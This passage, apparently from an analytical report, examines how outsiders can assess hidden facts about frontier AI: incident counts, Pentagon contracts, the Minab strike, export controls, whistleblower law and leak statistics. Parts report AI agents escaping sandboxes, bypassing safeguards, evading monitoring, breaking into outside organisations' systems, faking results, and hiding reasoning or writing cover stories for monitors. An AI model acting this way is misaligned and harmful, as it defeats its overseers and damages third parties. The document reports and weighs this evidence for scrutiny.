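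The claim that the break-in took less than 12 hours, which reached the headline of Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026), also calls for caution. According to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The two accounts can both be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful approach. They would then suggest that an attacker can exploit a weak supplier quickly, and the earlier failures would be some evidence that Anthropic's own defences worked.

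An arrest can also make a suspected intrusion public. On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by 凤凰网.

A criminal case can give outsiders better evidence than a company statement, because prosecutors have to support their allegations and the defence can challenge them. But it needs a suspect the authorities can identify and reach, which rules out many foreign hackers. A company that catches an employee may also prefer to dismiss them quietly, because a trial could expose its secrets. And the court will examine only what bears on the charges, so it may establish who planted a recorder without finding out what other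 information was taken.

The known intrusions are an unrepresentative sample because the people behind them either wanted publicity, as Cathedral did, or were caught. A competent spy tries to avoid both publicity and detection. The public cases show that outsiders have repeatedly gained access to internal discussions about AI. No theft of weights is publicly known, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened.

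### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported far more agent incidents than the companies had disclosed. Unnamed sources told Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which frontier models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The steps included bypassing safeguards, escaping test environments, hijacking websites and trying to evade monitoring.

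The tens of thousands of security incidents include both successful and unsuccessful attempts, in internal testing and in the real world. Some came from deliberate stress tests, in which a company tries to make its model misbehave, and most are not known to have caused any harm. The sources expected the total to grow. Most of the incidents were far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the most severe the company had seen. OpenAI was still worried enough to announce a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

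Mills offers a partial explanation for the size of the total. Companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many cases. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported that the model tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5% of certain runs. If that rate held for 200,000 runs, there would be

0.015 × 200,000 = 3,000 attempts.

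But the 1.5% rate came from adversarial experiments in which the model could not complete its task without escaping, so it does not apply to all runs. If 10,000 of the 200,000 runs were such experiments, the rate would give 150 attempts among them, and the number in the other 190,000 would remain unknown. That number might be close to zero, since most tasks give a model no reason to escape.

Anthropic's July review found a much lower rate, with unauthorised access to real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce eight or nine cases, rather than 3,000. The two rates are compatible because they measure different things. The 1.5% is the rate of attempts to leave a sandbox when there is no other way to succeed, while the 0.004% is the rate of actual break-ins at outside organisations during hacking tests where the model could have reached the internet.

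The Axios total is nearly impossible to interpret as a rate because it has no published denominator. If it stands for 20,000 incidents, the rate would be 4% over 500,000 runs, which is worse than Opus 5.5 did in experiments designed to tempt it. Over a billion runs, it would be 0.002%. The larger denominator is plausible, since OpenAI says it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs. The models could therefore be misbehaving routinely or extremely rarely.

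To be useful, a count of incidents needs a definition of what is counted, a denominator, a setting and some measure of severity. The table compares four published figures, including the 44 cases METR collected, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| Figure | Definition | Denominator | Setting | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
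| Three incidents (Anthropic) | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | 141,006 runs, six of them involved | Hacking tests without the usual monitoring and filters | Stolen credentials; access to one company's production data |
| 1.5% (Mills) | An attempt to escape a sandbox | Adversarial runs, number not reported | Tasks impossible without escaping | Not reported |
| Tens of thousands (Mills) | A step that outside evaluators would consider problematic | Not reported | Stress tests, other internal testing and real-world use | Mostly no known harm |
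| 44 cases (The Decoder) | Acting against users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results | None, as these are documented cases | Agents from several major developers | Mixed |

A definition also has to specify what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face is usually counted as one, but about 700 agents took part and Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions. Anthropic counted three incidents in six runs because four of the runs hit the same organisation. A company that switches from counting attacks to counting agents could report several hundred times as many incidents even if its models behave the same way.

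Severity matters most in deciding how worried to be, so a list of incidents that separates failed attempts, escapes that affected nobody, and break-ins that exposed somebody's data is much more informative than a single total. Investigators may put some incidents in the wrong category at first, because the harm can take months to discover. Even so, readers could tell a few serious attacks from thousands of blocked attempts.

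An examiner should also ask how hard the company looked for incidents. Better monitoring finds more of them, so a rising count can mean that models are behaving worse or that staff are paying more attention. A count of zero is hardest to interpret when nobody has searched. In June 2026 Anthropic could truthfully have said that it knew of no model breaking into an outside organisation during testing, although the first such break-in had happened in April.

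## Tracing AI companies' work for governments

When an AI company works for a government, it must keep the customer's secrets as well as its own. But governments record what they buy, and outsiders can read some of those records without the company's help. The United States is a favourable case for tracing this work because it publishes notices of large awards and a database of federal spending, and because its armed forces have used a frontier model in a war.

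### A $200 million award, from announcement to database

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The office said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows" for a variety of missions (CDAO 2025).

The Pentagon's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic's award alongside contracts for aircraft parts and building repairs. It describes prototypes for "critical national security challenges" in warfighting and office work, with completion expected in July 2026. Google's entry is identical apart from the name, address and agreement number. OpenAI's entry, published four weeks earlier in the Pentagon's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), differs by a few words. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these descriptions what any one company will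 build. When asked, an official gave Breaking Defense (2025) slightly more detail, saying that OpenAI would prototype agents, similar to virtual assistants, to take over mundane tasks.

The agreement number, HQ0883-25-9-0014, is the most useful detail in Anthropic's notice because readers can use it to find the award in federal spending data, which the commercial site HigherGov republishes. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists the award as worth up to $1,999,998, one hundredth of the announced $200 million. The larger figure was the most the Pentagon could spend under the agreement, and the smaller one is what it committed at signing. For all four companies together, the ceilings came to $800 million and the initial commitments to about $8 million.

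The database can also show what happened after the announcement. According to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, by the end of March 2026 the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar, but had committed only about $2 million. It may have bought more under other agreements. One of these is a one-year agreement for "AI platform training" that US Cyber Command gave OpenAI in October 2025. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* shows a commitment of $3.5 million, more than the Pentagon had committed under the announced agreement. The Pentagon's daily notices normally cover only awards of at least $7.5 million, so a reader of the notices would have missed the Cyber Command agreement.

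An AI company's award may also be recorded under another name. CDAO listed xAI among its four partners, but the third AI company in the July notice is AIQ Phase LLC of San Francisco. xAI almost certainly took the award through this entity, since the office, date and amount all match and the other three companies have their own notices. But xAI's name appears in neither the notice nor HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*. Searching by office, date and amount as well as by company name can help find such awards.

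All four awards are prototype other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as flexible, legally binding instruments that are exempt from some ordinary contract rules. They let the Pentagon move quickly and attract companies that dislike its paperwork. Ordinary contracts contain many standard clauses that anyone can look up, but the parties to an other transaction agreement negotiate most of the terms themselves, so a reader who hasn't seen the agreement can't safely guess what is in it.

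The table shows what outsiders can learn about Anthropic's award from these records, the company's statements and later press coverage.

| Question | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $200 million ceiling; $1,999,998 committed at signing | Spending on Claude through other firms |
| Duration | July 2026 in the notice; July 2027 in the database | The reason for the difference |
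| Model version | Anthropic mentions Claude Gov, a family of models built for national security customers | Which version the Pentagon uses, and for what |
| Tasks | Prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data | The individual projects |
| Permitted uses | Two uses that Anthropic refused to allow | The text of the terms |
| Altered safeguards | Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude Gov refuses less often when handling classified material | Which refusals it changed, and how it tested the result |
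| Results | The two sides planned to exchange performance data | The data, including any failures |

The entry on permitted uses is there only because Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out. If Anthropic had quietly agreed to the Pentagon's terms, the public might still not know that the issue had come up. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its technology, and Anthropic refused to accept fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which would stop military contractors from using its models, and signed an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI described its own terms in public and argued that they were safer than Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal,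 Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

Anthropic also sued. A lawsuit can reveal more than a press release, because each side has to support its claims and much of what it files is public, but few suppliers sue their customers.

### Sales through other companies

Government staff often use a model through another company's product. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that Microsoft's cloud service had approval to offer OpenAI's models at the highest security classification before OpenAI won its Pentagon award. LexisNexis notes that OpenAI later changed its agreement with Microsoft so that rival cloud firms could sell OpenAI's models to national security customers, and OpenAI now also works with Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic says that Claude is part of Palantir's software on classified networks.

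In these arrangements the agency pays the cloud firm or contractor, so the spending database may show a large award to Palantir or Microsoft without mentioning the AI model, and a search for "Anthropic" will not find it. CDAO's announcement is more useful than the contract data because it names Ask Sage, Advana and the Maven Smart System, three of the Pentagon platforms through which staff use commercial models. An examiner can look up who runs each platform and search for that company's contracts.

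Spending is also a poor measure of use when the price is nominal. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, announced that it had arranged for all three branches of government to get Claude for $1 (GSA, 2025). Thousands of officials could have used it every day without visibly changing federal spending. A newer agreement for ChatGPT charges agencies for what they consume, and GSA says they can order through its standing catalogue of suppliers. Payments should therefore follow use more closely.

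Secret awards may not appear in public records, because federal reporting rules exclude awards whose publication would compromise national security. The Pentagon's other data come out about 90 days late. An empty search result is therefore weak evidence that the government made no award.

### Freedom-of-information requests

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request documents that agencies have not published, such as an agreement, its statement of work, test reports or officials' emails. Agencies can reject vague requests, so it helps to quote the agreement number and name particular documents. The agency formally has 20 working days to respond but often takes much longer. It must release whatever it can reasonably separate from exempt material, and a requester who disagrees with its decision can appeal and then sue.

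Two of the Act's nine exemptions matter most for AI. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, which would include most details of how the military uses a model in operations. Agencies sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court widened it in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, by ruling that an agency need not show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Information can qualify if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Before releasing such material, the agency usually asks the company whether it objects.

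For other transaction agreements, a separate law also lets the Pentagon withhold proposals, and any business plans and technical information submitted in confidence, for five years. A document about the 2025 prototypes might therefore not come out until 2030, by which time the models involved would probably be out of use.

A request can be worthwhile even if most of the pages come back blacked out. Agencies have to mark each deletion with the exemption they relied on, so the requester can see whether it protects the government's secrets or the company's. If a passage about safeguards carries only Exemption 4, the company could choose to publish it. The Act does not cover the company's own files.

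### Claude, Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, was using the Maven Smart System, and Claude was one of the AI tools in it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Maven as the Pentagon's flagship AI software platform and Palantir as its main industrial partner. Palantir's contract paid for the platform, so nobody could have traced this use of Claude from the notice of Anthropic's own award.

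Press accounts of what Claude did there conflict. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets, which leaves open what each tool within Maven contributed. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) called one published description of Claude's role inaccurate.

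The Times account is probably safer to rely on. The military says it struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so the claim that Claude suggested about 1,000 may come from somebody confusing the two numbers. The difference matters because a suggested target is much closer to a decision to strike than a point of interest, which might be only a building for an analyst to look at.

Reports on the cause agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school was inside the perimeter of a naval base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis cited by Air Force Times. In March, officials told the Times that they had looked into whether AI was to blame and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Bloomberg's account in September gave AI a larger role. Investigators pointed to flawed intelligence, old imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according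 to Erfan's summary of that account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts are compatible if an outdated database entry led Maven to recommend the site and nobody caught the mistake. None of them shows that Claude was involved in that recommendation. Erfan's headline also overstates the evidence in the article. The Pentagon had not publicly blamed AI or anything else, and Bloomberg's sources were officials describing an unreleased review.

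In public, the Pentagon has said mainly that it is investigating. In March, Hegseth promised a thorough investigation. An official told KEYT that investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and that the delay since then was due to failures going back years that needed further examination. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither accepted blame nor formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

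Legislators have had little more success than journalists in getting answers. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members were still pressing for the findings of the Pentagon's investigation four months later. The Senate Armed Services Committee then approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases them, Amnesty International USA said. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and is using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This suggests that commanders saw a problem with their checks, but they could have made the same changes whether or not AI contributed to the strike.

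The companies' statements don't settle the matter either. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played, saying "we don't know exactly how these models were used" (Manson and Chang, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*).

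Most of the hidden facts about frontier AI are known to someone at the developer. In this case, however, the Pentagon ran Claude on its own classified network, inside Palantir's software, and apparently did not share the records with Anthropic. An Anthropic employee might have had nothing to leak, and a law requiring Anthropic to report how the military used Claude would not have revealed it. To find out, an outsider would need the Pentagon's records, and perhaps Palantir's.

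Amodei nevertheless said he thought Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision had been obeyed. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that he couldn't know this without knowing how the model was used. The objection is fair, although Amodei may have been relying on what he knew of military procedure. The retired general David Petraeus also said he believed a human had made the final call, but neither statement is evidence from the strike itself.

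Even if outsiders could confirm that a human made the decision, they would not know how carefully. Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means an average of one every 86 seconds. If a single person had reviewed them all, they would have been approving targets without real scrutiny. Fifty people working around the clock would have had 72 minutes for each target, and planners had probably studied many of the sites before the war. Outsiders know how many targets the military struck, but they would also need to know how many people reviewed them and how long they spent on each one.

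### A classified test for frontier models

Governments also hold evidence about the models themselves. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

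The order also sets up a voluntary framework under which a company can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The company can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The order states that nothing in the framework's section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

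Anyone can read the procedure, but not the tests or the threshold. The order does not require the government to list the covered models or say how many there are. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a few outsiders may see some results. If a company announces that its model is not covered, readers won't know how close it came to the threshold. They also can't check whether the NSA treats companies consistently, which is a concern when the government is in a lawsuit with one of them.

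### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The main primary source is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company received a letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June telling it to deny all foreign nationals, including those it employed, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It decided it could comply only by shutting off both models for every customer.

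According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the directive and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders cannot tell from its statement whether the report contained everything the government had.

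Outsiders know the government's side mainly from a reportedly leaked copy of the letter and from sympathetic accounts. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, says officials also worried about military intelligence users in China and Russia. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 does not address that concern, which was about who might use the models as well as about one jailbreak. Commerce allowed access for selected partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, citing "progress" on safeguards and on the risk of diversion to foreign users.

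That outcome has several possible explanations. Anthropic may have fixed a serious weakness, or officials may have overreacted and needed a dignified way to back down. An outsider would need the jailbreak, tests of it before and after any fix, and the same tests on rival models to tell which explanation is right. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, notes that there was no neutral way to settle the dispute. A court could not easily have provided one, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review.

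### The case for keeping such evidence secret

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Anyone can use a published jailbreak to bypass a model's safeguards, at least until the developer blocks it. If officials published the tasks in a cyber benchmark, companies could train models on them, and the scores would no longer be a reliable measure of ability. Foreign spies could use a list of covered models to identify the ones most worth stealing. Details of the model inside a targeting system could help an enemy feed it deceptive data. Officials may also need to protect an intelligence source that alerted them to a threat.

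Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort in 2023, thinks the government should publish some of its evaluations alongside the classified ones. He answers the objection that this would show adversaries what to evade by noting that the cryptographic algorithms protecting federal systems are public. This analogy fits testing methods and error rates better than the tests themselves. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, because its security depends on a secret key, but a hacking test can lose its value once models have trained on the answers. Officials could often describe their methods and error rates without giving away the tasks.

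The security case for secrecy also weakens as time passes and when the fact is more general. A working jailbreak is dangerous on the day someone finds it, but nine months after Minab, it is harder to see how an enemy would benefit from learning whether Maven recommended the school as a target. Officials might reply that any answer reveals something about how the system chooses targets, but they also have reason to avoid embarrassment and legal liability. Outsiders who see only a refusal cannot tell which of these motives led to it.

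### Models the government may not know about

A government that can classify evidence may still lack the evidence it needs. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that AI companies use the most capable models internally for months before anyone else learns of them, and that the June policies did little about this. AFPI estimates that these models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026, which is close to the estimate from METR's chart.

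The voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409 gives the government access before a planned release. If a company has no plans to release a model, the 30-day period never begins. The order mentions models "under development", but AFPI points out that it is unclear whether this includes access or testing, and at what stage. The export controls had a similar gap. In the reportedly leaked letter, Commerce named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but no successors, so a foreign employee barred from using Mythos 5 could legally have used a more capable successor.

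Mythos Preview illustrates how much the timing could matter. If the order had already been in force and Anthropic had given the government the full 30 days before the partner release on 7 April, that period would have begun on 8 March. Staff would already have been using the model widely for 12 days.

Companies have let government institutes test some models before release, and Anthropic says US officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. AFPI therefore overstates its case when it says such models are "entirely unknown" to the government. But officials saw these models because the companies chose to show them. AFPI's clearest example of a company the government cannot see into is Safe Superintelligence, which was founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and has never released a model.

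Its strongest argument is that if a foreign government stole an undisclosed model, it could attack American systems with better tools than their defenders had, and US officials might not know the tools existed. This argument does not depend on any company behaving badly.

AFPI offers three remedies. The government could interpret the voluntary framework to include undisclosed models, require companies to submit each model that beats their previous best on the classified benchmark, or have them report regularly on their strongest internal models. The first would still depend on companies' cooperation. AFPI says the president could impose the second, but does not identify a law that would let him do so. Regular reports would be the least intrusive way to tell officials that a model exists, though officials would have to trust the companies' own scores unless they could also test the models.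 AFPI could cite only "some reports" for its claim that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June.

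## Weighing leaks, whistleblowers and silence

A claim like the one AFPI repeated, that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June, usually starts with an insider. Outsiders then have to judge how much that person could have known. When no insider has spoken, outsiders have to judge whether the silence means there was nothing to tell.

### How much an employee knows

Employees know less than outsiders tend to assume. *How useful is the information you get*, a Redwood Research post by Buck and Anders, compares the information from a job at an AI company with early access to what Buck would otherwise learn later, including rumours. Buck, who drafted the post and works outside the AI companies, counted only information that helps make AI go well. Buck's median guess was that the job is as useful as seeing 2.5 months ahead. Company staff gave Buck similar answers, though nobody has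 surveyed them properly.

Most outsiders would gain more than that from such a job. Buck talks to company researchers all the time and occasionally hears what sounds like a leak of important proprietary information, while a legislator or a general reporter starts out knowing much less.

Buck thinks the most valuable private information is about how companies train their models to behave, what goes wrong and how staff deal with it. Little of the advantage now comes from knowing about hidden models, though early knowledge of capabilities used to matter more. OpenAI finished the first stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the reasoning model o1 secret for about ten months. Competition has shortened these delays, but Buck and Anders think they could grow again if one company pulls clearly ahead.

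Compartmentalisation limits what any one employee can report. Buck guesses that a technical employee's knowledge covers more than half of the gap between what a well-informed outsider knows and what the chief executive knows, but the rest could include the project an examiner is asking about. An employee who has seen no sign of that project may just work on another team. Insiders can also see evidence without recognising it. At OpenAI, staff saw the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the leaders of incident response missed its significance.

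### What speaking can cost

Confidentiality agreements bar employees from sharing non-public facts, and non-disparagement agreements also bar criticism, even if it relies only on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. People who sign such an agreement have good reason not to complain about it, so outsiders hear mostly from those who refuse.

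Owning shares can keep employees quiet even when no contract clause forbids them to speak. An employee with most of their savings in company shares loses money if a warning lowers the shares' value, and so do their colleagues.

Someone who takes documents also risks a trade-secret claim. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover giving the same document to a reporter, and it is doubtful whether it covers reports of dangerous but legal conduct. The EU's trade-secrets directive has a broader exception for people who reveal misconduct or wrongdoing to protect the general public interest.

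Employees may also fear losing their jobs, and retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither, probably, can most of her former colleagues, who have to decide whether to raise their own concerns.

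### Protected disclosures and leaks

A protected disclosure is a report that the law protects a person from retaliation for making. The law must cover the person, the recipient and the subject, and an unauthorised release that fails any of these conditions is a leak. An engineer who sends a memo to the state attorney general may be making a protected disclosure, but may be breaking a contract by sending the same memo to a newspaper.

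No single US federal law protects all whistleblowers. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Laws protecting private-sector workers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body might have had no protection. Anthropic's staff may have some extra protection since the company listed its shares, because the laws Congress passed after the Enron scandal and the 2008 financial crisis protect employees who report that a listed company has deceived investors.

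Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who warn about dangers that break no law, a protection government employees already have. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended it to contractors. Neither version had become law by 20 August, when Sayidali and colleagues published their article.

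California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers to use contracts or policies to stop employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law. National Law Review lists the permitted recipients as the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee and authorised investigators, which leaves out journalists.

Section 1107 of the California Labor Code (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that every employee can report a violation of SB 53's requirements, but that only "covered employees" can safely warn of a catastrophic risk that involves no violation. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing,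 managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes many staff. An engineer who sees something alarming while training a model may not qualify, and LawAI calls the boundary ambiguous.

Legislators removed contractors from the bill's protection, according to a California Assembly analysis. Some people who test models before release work for contractors.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says the company has to update the employee every month and give its directors a summary every quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that directors or officers accused in the report do not get the summary. An anonymous employee may still be easy to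 identify if only five people saw the transcript they reported.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including contractors and former employees, and the AI Act applies it to breaches of the Act's own rules. It can protect someone who goes to the press, such as when regulators have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But it protects reports of breaches, so it doesn't cover reports of a danger that no EU rule addresses. It may also do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco.

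Except in those EU cases, the protected routes lead mostly to officials and managers, who may keep what they hear confidential. Better whistleblower laws could therefore help the government learn much more without the public learning anything. Public silence might even become weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, if employees who would once have called a reporter start writing to the attorney general instead.

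### What two dozen sources can establish

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The article, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They described arguments over whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and whether to train new ones at all. Sources also said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a cover story for the people monitoring them.

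The number of sources is good evidence that the debate is real and that some of the people closest to the models are frightened. The companies' replies don't contradict this. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model so that it could add more security.

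The article is much weaker evidence that the employees are right. It has no transcripts of the alleged deception and no measurements of how often it happened. It also doesn't give the share of staff who hold these views, so "many" could mean 50 people or 2,000. (Axios's September count of security incidents had the same problem.) Some of the sources work outside the two companies, and several may have been describing the same internal discussion. Worried people are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter.

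One of the claims can be partly checked. Sources told Mills that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones. The scores that Anthropic published ten days later suggest a lead of roughly three months, which is smaller than "far more powerful" implies. But the scores cover only one of the two companies and don't measure how hard a model is to control.

An outsider would need the transcripts to check the claim about hidden reasoning, along with an account of how they were chosen and the number of runs they came from. Employees can describe a transcript from memory, but copying one carries much greater legal risk, so their testimony tends to reach outsiders without proof.

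People may ignore a true story because it lacks proof. The philosopher Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, recalls that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the National Security Agency (NSA) access to vast amounts of data. Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, who had worked at the NSA, also came forward. The three men's warnings had little effect, while Edward Snowden's in 2013 had more because he brought documents.

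### How much silence should change an estimate

Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is running some hidden programme, and nothing about it has come out. Bayes' rule gives the new probability as

0.2 × (1 − s) / (0.2 × (1 − s) + 0.8),

where s is the chance that the programme, if it existed, would have surfaced by now. If s is 40%, silence lowers the estimate from 20% to 13%. If s is 90%, it lowers it to 2.4%. The formula assumes that no convincing report would appear if the programme did not exist.

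Rumours need a slightly different calculation, because people also spread false ones. If a rumour had a 40% chance of circulating about a real programme and a 20% chance of circulating about an imaginary one, hearing it should raise the estimate that the programme exists from 20% to 33%. If the rumour was equally likely in both cases, hearing it should not change the estimate.

The difficult part is estimating s. The best-known attempt to calculate something like it comes from the physicist David Robert Grimes. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would have come out long ago. His model gives the chance L that N people will expose a secret within t years:

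L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Here p is the chance that one person exposes the secret in a given year, by accident or on purpose. Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by then. The NSA's PRISM surveillance programme stayed secret for six years in an agency of 30,000 people, which gives about 4 leaks per million people per year. The Tuskegee syphilis study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from infected men, gives almost the same rate. The FBI's misuse of forensic evidence stayed secret for six years among about 500 people, which gives about 250 leaks per million people per year, about 60 times the PRISM rate.

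OpenAI's 2023 hack became public about 15 months after executives told the staff. If around 500 people knew, the same method gives a rough rate for an AI company of 1.6 leaks per 1,000 people per year, more than six times the FBI rate.

For a team of 5,000 at the FBI rate, φ is 0.71, and the chance of exposure within a year is 1 − e^(−0.71), or 51%. The table compares that team with one of 50 and shows how a year of silence changes an initial estimate of 20%.

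| Leak rate | 50 people: chance of exposure in a year | Estimate after a year's silence | 5,000 people: chance of exposure in a year | Estimate after a year's silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (4.09 per million) | 0.02% | 20.0% | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| FBI (2.45 per 10,000) | 1.2% | 19.8% | 51% | 11% |
| OpenAI hack (1.6 per 1,000, if 500 knew) | 7.5% | 18.8% | 63% | 8.4% |

A year of silence about a 50-person team is almost no evidence that nothing is being hidden, even at the highest leak rate. For the 5,000-person team, the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on which rate applies. A secret held by that many people would take a little over three years to reach a 90% chance of exposure at the FBI rate, but more than a century at the PRISM rate.

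### Problems with the model

Critics found an error in Grimes's formula within days of publication. A commenter on the journal's website pointed out that the calculated chance of a secret having already come out could fall over time if the number of people keeping it shrank (nmrqip, 2016, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*). The commenter compared this to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the equation about five weeks after the paper appeared. The formula for a group of constant size, which the table uses, did not change.

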